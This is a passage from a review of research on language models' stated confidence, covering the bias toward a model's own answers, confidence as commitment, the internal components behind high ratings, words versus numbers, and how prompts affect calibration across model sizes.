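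Base models have had no later training, so they partly show how much of the problem comes from learning from text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models to give a percentage for every option of MMLU questions. The base versions had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52, so learning from text alone produces large errors. But the tuned version in its normal chat format was worse in all six cases, by 0.16 to 0.27. Tao and colleagues found that tuning improved calibration in the Qwen3 models when each model rated only the answer it had chosen. Stated confidence therefore depends on tuning as well as text, and whether tuning helps calibration depends on what the model has to rate.

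This explanation predicts that stated confidence will barely change with model size. Developers usually train the models in a family on similar text, so small and large versions should pick up the same habits. The Qwen3 and Llama 4 pairs fit that prediction, as do the seven small models in Cacioli's test, but none of these studies was designed to check it.

### Bias toward the model's own answer

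People often find errors in someone else's work more easily than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar bias. A chat prompt labels each piece of text as the user's or the model's, so researchers can present the same answer as either.

As before, each model rated the four options of an MMLU question one at a time. In one version, the option appeared as the model's earlier reply. In the other, it was part of the user's message. The researchers then asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways:

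- a percentage
- a phrase from a seven-step list between "very low" and "very high"
- the token probability of a reply that the answer was true

Only one of the four options is correct, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure. When the options came from the user, the totals were between 135% and 243%. Percentages had the highest totals in both versions, equivalent to an average confidence of about 79% in an option presented as the model's own and 61% in one presented as the user's.

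Presenting the user as the author thus removes about a third (72 of 215 points) of the amount by which the stated percentages exceed 100%. The bias is real, but most of the excess remains.

The direction of the effect is surprising because models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy, and this would raise confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to be confident in it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. They didn't test that idea separately.

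The table shows how many points higher the average confidence was when the option appeared as the model's own reply. Each cell lists the smaller model's figure first.

| Family and sizes (billions) | Percentages | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 | 8.1, 1.5 | 23.7, 2.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 and 30 | 19.5, 35.4 | 41.6, 46.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 | 12.1, 32.1 | 27.3, 19.8 |

The bias almost disappeared in the larger Llama model but grew in the larger Qwen3 model. In the larger Gemma 3 model, it grew for percentages but shrank for phrases. On GSM8K problems, the bias in Qwen3's stated percentages fell from 10 points in the smaller model to under 1 point in the larger one, although it grew on MMLU. GPT-5.2, whose size is not public, showed a bias of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases on MMLU. Neither these results nor the proposed cause gives a reason to expect the bias to shrink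 steadily as models get larger.

The main experiment measures how labelling a text as the model's reply affects the model's stated confidence. This is not quite a test of whether models trust answers they produced themselves, because all four options are placed in the model's turn and the model would have chosen at most one of them. The wording also changes between the two versions, from "your answer" to "the answer", which could explain some of the difference. The difference was in the same direction on an open-ended version of MMLU, where stated percentages differed by an average of 16.5 points, so the bias doesn't depend on having a list of options.

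### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. He proposes that it instead shows how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Someone can be ready to defend an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so this readiness can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct.

His experiment adapts studies in which rodents and primates make a choice and later decide whether to wait for the reward. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without knowing that anything will follow. It later sees the question and its answer again, and decides whether to give a user the answer or reply "I don't know".

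Kumaran then calculates two AUROCs for the same stated confidence, one for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separates answers the model passed along from those it withheld. If confidence were mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict the decision only about as well as it predicts correctness.

He tested four models that answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) and four that reasoned first, including Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of the same Qwen3 model. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and type of confidence, the AUROC for the decision was on average 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

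Part of this gap might arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, its decisions would match its confidence perfectly, but a right answer could still have low confidence and a wrong one high confidence. The same model also produces the confidence and the decision, so a firm but false belief would affect both.

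Kumaran used token probability as a measure of the model's evidence for its answer. In the models that answered directly, it separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as numbers. He then removed from the stated confidence everything that token probability could predict. For confidence stated in phrases, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If the remainder had been extra evidence about the answer, it should have predicted correctness too.

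This argument is less secure for the reasoning models. Their uncertainty builds up over many steps, so the probability of the final answer summarizes it poorly. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did, which weakens the case for using token probability to measure evidence.

Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B. Right after the model answered, and before any mention of withholding the answer, one classifier could predict whether the model would later withhold it, with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The activity fell into two separate groups, holding about 84% and 16% of the answers, close to the 84.7% the model passed on and the 15.3% it withheld. Changing the activity along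 a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers.

These results show what the ordering of stated confidence reflects, but they don't directly explain its level, which AUROC doesn't measure. The two may be linked. If the stated number mostly reflects whether an answer is on the "pass on" side, and most answers are, most numbers will be near the top of the scale. Kumaran doesn't test this link.

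He didn't compare sizes either. The smallest of his open models has 27 billion parameters, and no two of them come from the same generation of a model family and differ only in size. The median gap between the two AUROCs was similar for models that answered directly (0.13) and models that reasoned first (0.16). The commitment explanation doesn't by itself imply any effect of size. But if larger models are right more often and stand by their answers just as readily, accuracy will rise with size while stated confidence stays the same, roughly as in the size comparisons by Shen and by Tao and colleagues.

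### Components that push the number up

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in place of the model's. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers such as 85 or 90 over low numbers such as 10 or 20 just before it wrote its confidence. They kept the cases where the replacement sharply reduced this preference and traced which connections inside the model carried the difference.

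A very small part of each model accounted for most of its preference for high numbers. Of the several hundred thousand possible connections between a model's components, the strongest 3,000 (less than 0.6%) reproduced at least about 70% of the preference, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, where a model processes text just before producing its output. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same on different question sets.

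The researchers also weakened the signal from the ten strongest components while each model was stating its confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in the Llama model. On MMLU it fell less, from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama. This is good evidence that the components help cause the high stated confidence.

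Although the group searched for these components in cases where the model was wrong, the components don't seem to detect errors. In one question from a control test, Qwen2.5 3B gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct answer "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest" and the absurd "board game". Across the test questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by almost the same amount, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the group's scale. The components seem to write a high number for whatever answer the model has settled on, right or wrong.

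The researchers selected cases in which the correct answer lowered the preference, which partly explains the reduction for correct answers, so the similar reductions for wrong replacements are more informative. None of the top ten components were the same in cases where the correct answer raised the preference. The study therefore explains one kind of overconfidence, but not everything that affects a model's stated confidence.

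The control test fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment. It also shows that the own-answer bias can't fully explain the high confidence. Zhao and colleagues placed every replacement in the model's turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with their options, but the replacements still lost much of the original answer's high confidence. Labelling text as the model's own reply raises confidence, and so does a match with the answer the model actually gave.

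Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5 7B and again found the important components in the middle and later layers. Before any intervention, this model was more miscalibrated than the 3-billion-parameter version on both question sets used in this check. Its ECE was 0.647 on PopQA, compared with 0.492 for the smaller model, and 0.626 on NQ-Open, a set of questions taken from Google searches, compared with 0.551. Unless the larger model answered fewer questions correctly, its stated confidence must have been higher.

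Because the components respond to the chosen answer and not to whether it is correct, this explanation gives no reason to expect stated confidence to fall as models grow. Testing this would require repeating the search in much larger models. The largest model in the study by Zhao and colleagues has 7 billion parameters and the smallest in Kumaran's has 27 billion, so it is unclear whether the components found in the small models and the state found in Gemma 4 31B are part of the same mechanism.

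## Do confidence words work better than numbers, and does that depend on size?

Models' percentages cluster at a few high, round values, so an obvious alternative is to ask for words. Words appear to work better than numbers in several comparisons, especially for small models, but much of the advantage comes from how researchers turn the words into scores, and most of it disappears in the largest models.

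Researchers use "linguistic confidence" for three different things:

- a phrase that the model picks from a list in the prompt, such as "likely" or "almost certain"
- a grade on a short scale, such as a letter from A to E or a word from "very low" to "very high"
- hedges in ordinary prose, such as "I think", which a second language model reads and converts to a score

Each of these needs a rule for converting words to numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list three common rules for free wording: values that people assign to each expression, values fitted on questions with known answers, and another model's judgement. They also warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

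### Phrases from a list

Tian and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and for one phrase, from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", that described how likely the guess was to be correct. They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. The first used a social media survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second used how often the model was right when it chose each phrase, with the values fitted on four fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth. Phrases that the model hardly ever used kept their survey values.

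The choice of conversion can change a model's measured calibration even when its replies stay the same. Suppose a model says "highly likely" on 500 questions and is right on 300 of them. If the survey value for the phrase is 0.9, the model is overconfident by 30 points. Fitting the value to the model's accuracy, which is a form of recalibration, gives 0.6 and removes the error. A model that said "almost certain" every time could reach an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero this way without helping a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

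Tian and colleagues recalibrated the numbers too, using temperature scaling, which fits a single setting that shifts all of a model's confidences together. The table averages their ECE figures over three question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. All the numeric results come from the prompt that asks for one guess and its probability.

| Model | Numbers, as stated | Words, survey values | Numbers, rescaled | Words, fitted values |
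|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.082 |
| GPT-4 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Claude 1 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Claude 2 | 0.207 | 0.235 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.204 | 0.101 | 0.071 |

Confidence words with fitted values have about a third of the ECE of the numbers models state, but fitting accounts for about nine tenths of this apparent advantage. Replacing numbers with words and giving each word the value people assigned it in a survey lowers the average ECE by only 0.016. Fitting the values lowers it by another 0.133. With survey values, words had the lower ECE in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On trivia, Llama 2 70B had an ECE of 0.179 with words and 0.071 with numbers.

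Fitted words still beat rescaled numbers by 0.03 on average. That comparison favours the words, because their mapping had a separate value for each common phrase and was fitted on 80% of the questions, while the temperature scaling used for the numbers had one setting, fitted on 20%.

Lower ECE also did not make the words better at picking out errors. Numbers had a higher AUC, the accuracy-based measure Tian and colleagues use, than survey-based words in 11 of 15 comparisons and than fitted words in 13 of 15. Fitting usually lowered the words' AUC slightly, probably because it can give two phrases nearly the same value or swap their order. Tian and colleagues concluded that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words, which surprised them because language models have long had trouble representing numbers.

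These results reveal little about the effect of size, because only the Llama model has a public parameter count. With survey values, words helped both GPT models by about 0.05, made almost no difference to Claude 1 or Llama 2, and hurt Claude 2. These differences line up more with developer than with capability. But while both GPT models chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on trivia and science, the shift was much clearer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

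### Letters and word grades

Yang and colleagues tried two short scales as alternatives to a percentage. One ran from E (very low confidence) to A (very high), and the other used "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". They converted both to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, without using a survey or fitting the values.

This conversion caps confidence at 0.9, so it can make a small model look better calibrated and a large one look worse, even if both are equally sure of everything they write. At 60% accuracy, a model that always chose the top grade would have an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.35 if it always stated 95%. At 97% accuracy, the ECEs would be 0.07 and 0.02, respectively.

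The researchers compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to larger ones, ranging from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to GPT-4o. In both groups, another change helped more than either scale. The prompts they single out for small and for large models both ask for a probability between 0 and 1.

Small models can also fail to use a verbal scale at all. Most of the small models in Cacioli's trivia test failed this way with its awkward ten-step prompt.

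### Hedges that a second model reads

The most favourable evidence for words comes from Tao and colleagues' test of 80 models, which were prompted to hedge their wording if unsure. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated how certain each reply sounded without its percentage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions to Llama gave example scores of 0.8 for an answer beginning "I think", 0.6 for one beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", and 0 for a refusal.

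On average over the 80 models, the judged hedges beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. The other two methods were the stated percentage and token probability. The average hides a strong dependence on size, which shows when models from one family are compared:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, hedges | ECE, numbers | ECE, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
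| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.663 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.370 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.298 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.616 | 0.757 | 0.525 | 0.372 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.234 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.361 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.638 | 0.718 | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.165 | 0.183 |

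In all three families, the AUROC advantage of hedges shrinks with size, from 0.16–0.24 in the smallest model to less than 0.03 in the largest, because numeric confidence improves while hedges stay level or get slightly worse. Among commercial models, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.748 with either method, while DeepSeek-chat and Grok 3 beta did better with numbers on AUROC and ECE. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 range, hedges had the higher AUROC only in the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano.

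### Why the smallest models look so good

A model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose confidence percentages are close to random, is unlikely to express its doubts in prose better than a model fifty times larger. The likelier explanation, given by Tao and colleagues, is that the judge tends to mark replies that ignore the instructions as doubtful, and many of those replies are wrong.

An invented example shows how far this alone can go. Take a model that gets 250 of 1,000 questions right. Suppose that 60% of its wrong replies and 10% of its right ones are malformed, that the judge marks all of these as doubtful, and that it gives every other reply the same high score. When a score has only two levels,

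AUROC = 0.5 + (w − r) / 2,

where w is the share of wrong replies marked doubtful and r is the share of right replies marked doubtful. Here the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.75, about what the smallest Qwen3 model scored, even though the invented model never expressed a doubt.

The same effect lowers ECE, because the judge's low scores pull down average confidence. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. For Qwen3 0.6B, that limit is 0.91 for the percentages and 0.60 for the judge's scores of its hedges. For Qwen3 32B, the limits are 0.93 and 0.92, so there is no sign that the judge scored the larger model's prose as much more cautious than its percentages.

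Untuned models follow instructions less reliably than tuned ones, and the results for the untuned Qwen3 0.6B fit this explanation. Its percentages had an AUROC of 0.501, while its judged replies reached 0.784, the highest value for any non-reasoning Qwen3 model. These figures exclude replies that the researchers' program could not read, so the effect must come from milder failures to follow instructions.

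The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have noticed errors itself. It saw the question and the model's short analysis, and it answered 78.7% of the same questions correctly when it took the test. It was told to rate only how certain the reply sounded, but a capable reader may find a muddled argument less certain. If so, part of the score measures the judge's knowledge. This would help small models most, since the judge knows much more than they do. The study did not test for this effect.

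Tao and colleagues tested whether the judge could interpret hedging words by giving it sentences such as "Laura believes it is somewhat likely that their boss owns a blue car", covering 13 expressions, 20 statements and 30 names. The judge's ratings rose steadily with the strength of the expression. That is good evidence that it can interpret a clear hedge, but it doesn't show how it scores a reply that has no hedge or ignores the format. The researchers call the test small and say that the judge's general reliability is unclear.

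A developer could still use a low score from the judge as a warning that a small model's answer is probably wrong. But the score would reflect the answer's form, so the warning would become less reliable if better training taught the model to follow the format without making it more accurate.

### Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

A different test compares hedges with the model's own uncertainty and not with the right answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked a model the same question 20 more times and took the share of new answers that did not contradict the original as its intrinsic confidence. A judge model then rated how decisively the original answer was worded. For an answer with one claim,

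faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

If a model answers without hedging that someone was born in 1961, but 8 of its 20 new answers contradict this, its decisiveness is 1, its intrinsic confidence is 0.6 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it had hedged and the judge had rated its decisiveness at 0.6, its faithfulness would be 1.

Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness so that every level of intrinsic confidence from 0 to 1 counted equally. If a model always answers decisively, its faithfulness on each answer equals its intrinsic confidence, so it scores about 0.5 on average, which is the baseline.

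The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini (Nano, Pro and Ultra) on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, all five scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. When the prompt asked them to hedge if uncertain, scores on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things, rose with size within the Gemini range: 0.51 for Nano, 0.57 for Pro and 0.70 for Ultra. But Ultra fell back to 0.53 when the researchers added example answers to the prompt, and its best score on questions from Google searches was 0.59. The models hedged more when asked, but often on answers they gave consistently, while they stayed decisive on answers that kept changing.

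Later work found the same weakness in more models and a smaller effect of size. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 16 models and ten question sets, and also rechecked how decisiveness was scored. On 300 answers with hedges inserted, scores from the 2024 setup correlated only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for the new study's judge and prompt. The exact values from 2024 are therefore uncertain, but the basic finding that models rarely hedge unprompted held up. The table shows average faithfulness in the new study for an ordinary prompt and for whichever hedging prompt worked best on each question set.

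| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ordinary prompt | Best hedging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Tulu 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Tulu 3 | 70 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The best score for Qwen2.5 rose by only 0.03 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger Tulu 3 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, did worse than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues conclude that size helps weakly within a family, and a regression over their 800 results also showed only a slight effect of size. The scores in the last column use the best prompt for each question set, which raises every model's score, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would see.

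These results do not contradict the high AUROCs in Tao and colleagues' test, because the two metrics measure different things. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an intrinsic confidence of 1, so a decisive tone is perfectly faithful but badly miscalibrated. Liu and colleagues found mostly weak links between faithfulness and how well a model's consistency matched its accuracy. Together, the studies suggest that a judge can learn something about a model's errors from its prose, but that hedges are a poor guide to how consistent the model's answers are.

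### One small model in words and in numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between words and numbers. It tested a single model, Qwen3 4B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on 450 short stories in which the text alone determines whether the model should be sure. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. The correct answer to whether it is in the yellow case is that it might be. If the story also rules out the white case, the correct answer is that it is.

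The model had to express this in three formats: completing a sentence about the object with "is" or "might be", replying "I don't know" where appropriate, or giving a confidence score from 1 to 5. It was consistently certain when the story justified it. In the 300 stories that left the answer open, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing the sentence, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when giving a score. The scoring was lenient towards numbers, since the researchers treated every score below 5 as uncertain. The 14% leaves out 61 replies in which the model listed the possibilities or repeated the facts, and counting these as acceptable would lower it to 11%.

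The researchers then looked inside the model for the signals behind these replies, using a tool that splits its activity into separate features. Certainty seemed to be the default, and many features active in both kinds of story carried it. Uncertainty depended on a small group of dedicated features that had to override the default. When the researchers suppressed the top 20 of these, the model stopped expressing uncertainty altogether in stories it had previously handled correctly. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect.

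Strengthening the uncertainty features repaired 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but it changed only 1 of the 241 wrong scores of 5. In those 241 cases, the model already gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, so strengthening the features could hardly change the score. In this model, the features that control "might" have almost no influence on the numeric score.

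The format probably accounts for some of the gap. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, which in the numeric version was "Confidence:", so the model had to rate an answer it had not yet given. A 5 could also be a reasonable reply from a model that is sure the question cannot be settled. In the verbal version, the reply began with "The stamp" and the model then chose between "is" and "might be", which is easier to interpret.

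The advantage of words was smaller for the same model on ordinary exam questions. In Tao and colleagues' test, Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.743 and an ECE of 0.328 with hedges, compared with 0.691 and 0.370 with numbers. In the stories, the doubt follows from the text in the prompt, while on an exam question the model has to recognize a gap in its own knowledge. Even on the stories, the verbal result depended on language. The model expressed uncertainty correctly in 64% of the open cases when the stories were translated into Chinese and 44% when they were translated into Italian.

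### What changes as models grow

Mazzaccara and colleagues tested only one model size, so their study cannot show whether the gap closes in larger models. Other evidence suggests that it narrows. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) examined how strongly a model's confidences agree when the prompt changes, including changes from numeric scales to lists of expressions, and reports that larger models' confidences were more stable. If a large model ranks its answers similarly in either format, the choice between words and numbers matters less. Stable confidence can still be too high, since agreement between prompts does not depend on accuracy.

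Training can also narrow the difference. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to match their hedges to how consistently they answer, and compares them with a version trained to output a number. The numeric version scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.78 for faithfulness on three sets of factual questions, slightly above the versions that used words. Its small lead is weak evidence for numbers, because it predicted the number by regression instead of writing it as text, so the judge's errors did not affect its score. The result does suggest that neither form is much harder to learn than the other.

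Neither words nor numbers work better at every model size. Below about 2 billion parameters, percentages are close to useless, and confidence that a second model judges from the prose looks much better mainly because malformed replies are often wrong. Between about 3 and 12 billion parameters, hedges have some advantage in models that answer without long reasoning, ranging from 0.02 of AUROC for Qwen3 8B to about 0.27 for the first version of Mistral 7B. Tao and colleagues did not measure how much of this advantage remains when the judge sees only well-formed replies. In the largest models, the two forms work about equally well, and a percentage takes less compute because it doesn't need a second model to read it.

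## Which prompts reduce overconfidence in small and in large models?

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to reduce overconfidence because it needs no training and no questions with known answers. In the broadest comparison, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did best with one small change, asking for the probability that the answer is correct. Larger models gained more from longer prompts that combine several changes or ask for several possible answers. Most of these prompts lower stated confidence or raise accuracy, but they do less to help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

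### What the prompts ask for

The table lists the main kinds of prompt that Yang, Tian, Xiong and their colleagues tested, with the core of the wording.

| Prompt | Core wording | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | "provide your answer and your confidence in this answer" | Baseline for the others |
| Probability wording | "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct" | Names the quantity that calibration measures |
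| Longer description | Consider "the task difficulty, your knowledge availability and other sources of uncertainty" | Points to reasons for doubt |
| Worked examples | One or five questions with answers and scores | Shows the format and that low scores are acceptable |
| Top-k | "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | Brings alternatives to mind |
| Chain-of-thought | "analyze step by step" | Improves the answer and may expose weak points |
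| Fresh session | "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" | People often find others' mistakes more easily than their own |
| Confidence per step | "give your confidence in each step" | One doubtful step lowers the total |

In a top-k prompt, the model gives k guesses and a probability for each, and researchers take the guess with the highest probability as its answer. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering other answers before responding makes people less overconfident.

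For confidence per step, Xiong and colleagues multiplied the individual values:

overall confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

Multiplying the confidences of five steps at 95% each gives 77%, and ten steps give 60%. This calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent and that any one of them makes the answer wrong, so it can give a long, correct solution too low a confidence.

### Seventeen prompts on small and large models

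Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts, ten of their own and seven based on prompts from Tian's and Xiong's groups. They compared small models (Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B) with large ones (Llama 3 70B, three Qwen1.5 models with 32 to 110 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o).

The small models improved most with the probability wording. Worked examples, ranked guesses and combinations of several changes made their confidence significantly less reliable. By contrast, examples and ranked guesses helped the large models more than the simple changes did. The best prompt for the large models combined the probability wording, the longer description, five worked examples and a request for a "best guess". With this prompt, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 7 points on average.

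Part of the apparent effect of the probability wording may come from the scale. The plain prompt asked for a percentage and the probability prompt asked for a number from 0 to 1, and changing the scale alone can change the confidence models state.

The examples may have confused the small models. In one example, the question is which country is Europe's largest silk producer, and the answer is "Environment of Italy", with 89% confidence. Another gives 8% confidence to a wrong answer about why the Moon has no weather. A large model can probably infer that the examples illustrate a format and a range of scores, while a small one may imitate them more literally. Yang and colleagues deleted replies that repeated an example's score, so copying the scores can't be the whole explanation.

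The 7-point average probably understates the error on any single kind of question. Yang and colleagues pooled ten question sets of very different difficulty, so underconfidence on easy sets can offset overconfidence on hard ones. The combined prompt raised the Brier score's resolution term only slightly, although it clearly improved how well GPT-4o's confidence separated right from wrong answers.

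Stated confidence depends more on how a prompt asks for confidence than on how it asks for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* scored the stability of stated confidence at 0.986 when only the request for an answer changed and at 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

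### Why two plain prompts gave different verdicts

Tian's and Xiong's groups disagreed in 2023 partly because they worded their prompts differently. When Yang and colleagues gave both prompts to the same models, Tian's plain prompt did better. Tian and colleagues asked for a "best guess" and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. Xiong and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a note that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is true.

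The questions probably contributed at least as much. With the plain prompts, GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.234 on Tian's school science questions. Its ECE was similar, at 0.234 to 0.260, on three of Xiong's sets (business ethics, sports and common-sense questions). Xiong's average was much higher, at 0.377, because the ECE was between 0.44 and 0.66 on law, dates, counting and grade-school mathematics. Several of these tasks need step-by-step working, which the plain prompt forbade. Tian and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for reasoning.

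### Asking for several guesses

Tian and colleagues compared one, two and four guesses. The table shows the ECE with one guess followed by the ECE with four.

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | School science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068, 0.054 | 0.234, 0.065 | 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024, 0.041 | 0.201, 0.056 | 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049, 0.075 | 0.265, 0.151 | 0.440, 0.372 |
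| Claude 2 | 0.072, 0.072 | 0.204, 0.048 | 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.105 | 0.386, 0.231 |

Asking for four guesses helped every model on science questions and on questions about misconceptions. On science, ECE fell by about half for Llama 2 70B and by almost three quarters for the GPT models. On misconceptions, Llama 2 70B improved about as much as GPT-4. Claude 1, also a large commercial model, improved least on misconceptions, so size alone doesn't explain how much a model benefits from this prompt.

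On trivia, the extra guesses made little difference or worsened calibration. GPT-4 was already within 0.024 of perfect calibration there, and a prompt that lowers confidence can easily make such a model underconfident.

Asking for four guesses with the top-k prompt changed the models' level of confidence more than it changed how they ranked answers by confidence. The accuracy-based AUC that Tian and colleagues use was higher with four guesses than with one in 5 of the 15 comparisons, lower in 9 and equal in 1. Simple rescaling of the one-guess numbers also brought GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions down to 0.084, close to the 0.065 it reached with four guesses. Unlike the top-k prompt, though, rescaling requires questions with known answers.

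### Higher accuracy or lower confidence

A prompt can reduce ECE by making a model's answers more accurate or by lowering its stated confidence. The table compares prompts using Xiong and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5, averaged over five question sets covering mathematics, dates, common sense, law and business ethics. As before, mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
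|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.7% | 0.414 | 0.921 | 0.576 |
| Chain-of-thought | 66.8% | 0.244 | 0.912 | 0.554 |
| Confidence per step | 63.9% | 0.238 | 0.877 | 0.600 |
| Top-k | 45.3% | 0.178 | 0.631 | 0.652 |

Chain-of-thought lowered ECE by 17 points and raised accuracy by 16, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from better answers. AUROC fell slightly. In the extreme case, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence on every mathematics problem and still had an ECE of 0.064, because about 94% of its answers were correct.

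Top-k instead lowered accuracy by 5 points, probably because the prompt allowed only guesses and probabilities, with no room to work through the problem. It also lowered the limit on mean confidence by 29 points and had the highest AUROC of the four prompts.

However, the paper gives two sets of ECE figures for top-k. The table uses 0.196 on mathematics and 0.261 on dates, but another comparison gives 0.398 and 0.401 for what seem to be the same tests. Those higher figures would raise top-k's average ECE to 0.246, level with chain-of-thought. Top-k would still have lowered stated confidence by a lot, but it would no longer be clearly the best calibrated.

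Tian and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting did not noticeably improve GPT-3.5's calibration on factual questions, whether the model reasoned before answering or before stating its confidence. This fits the accuracy explanation, because working through steps helps less when the answer depends on remembering a fact.

Telling a model to be confident or cautious made almost no difference to its calibration. Xiong and colleagues began the chain-of-thought prompt with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", and measured an ECE of 0.274 for the confident version and 0.281 for the cautious one.

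Asking the same question several times helped more than most rewording. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five chain-of-thought replies from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed as its confidence, average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730 and ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.187. Weighting each reply by its stated confidence lowered ECE further, to 0.148, so the stated numbers added some information. Xiong and colleagues recommend combining top-k prompts with repeated sampling, which takes several times as much computation as a single reply.

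### Judging the answer afresh

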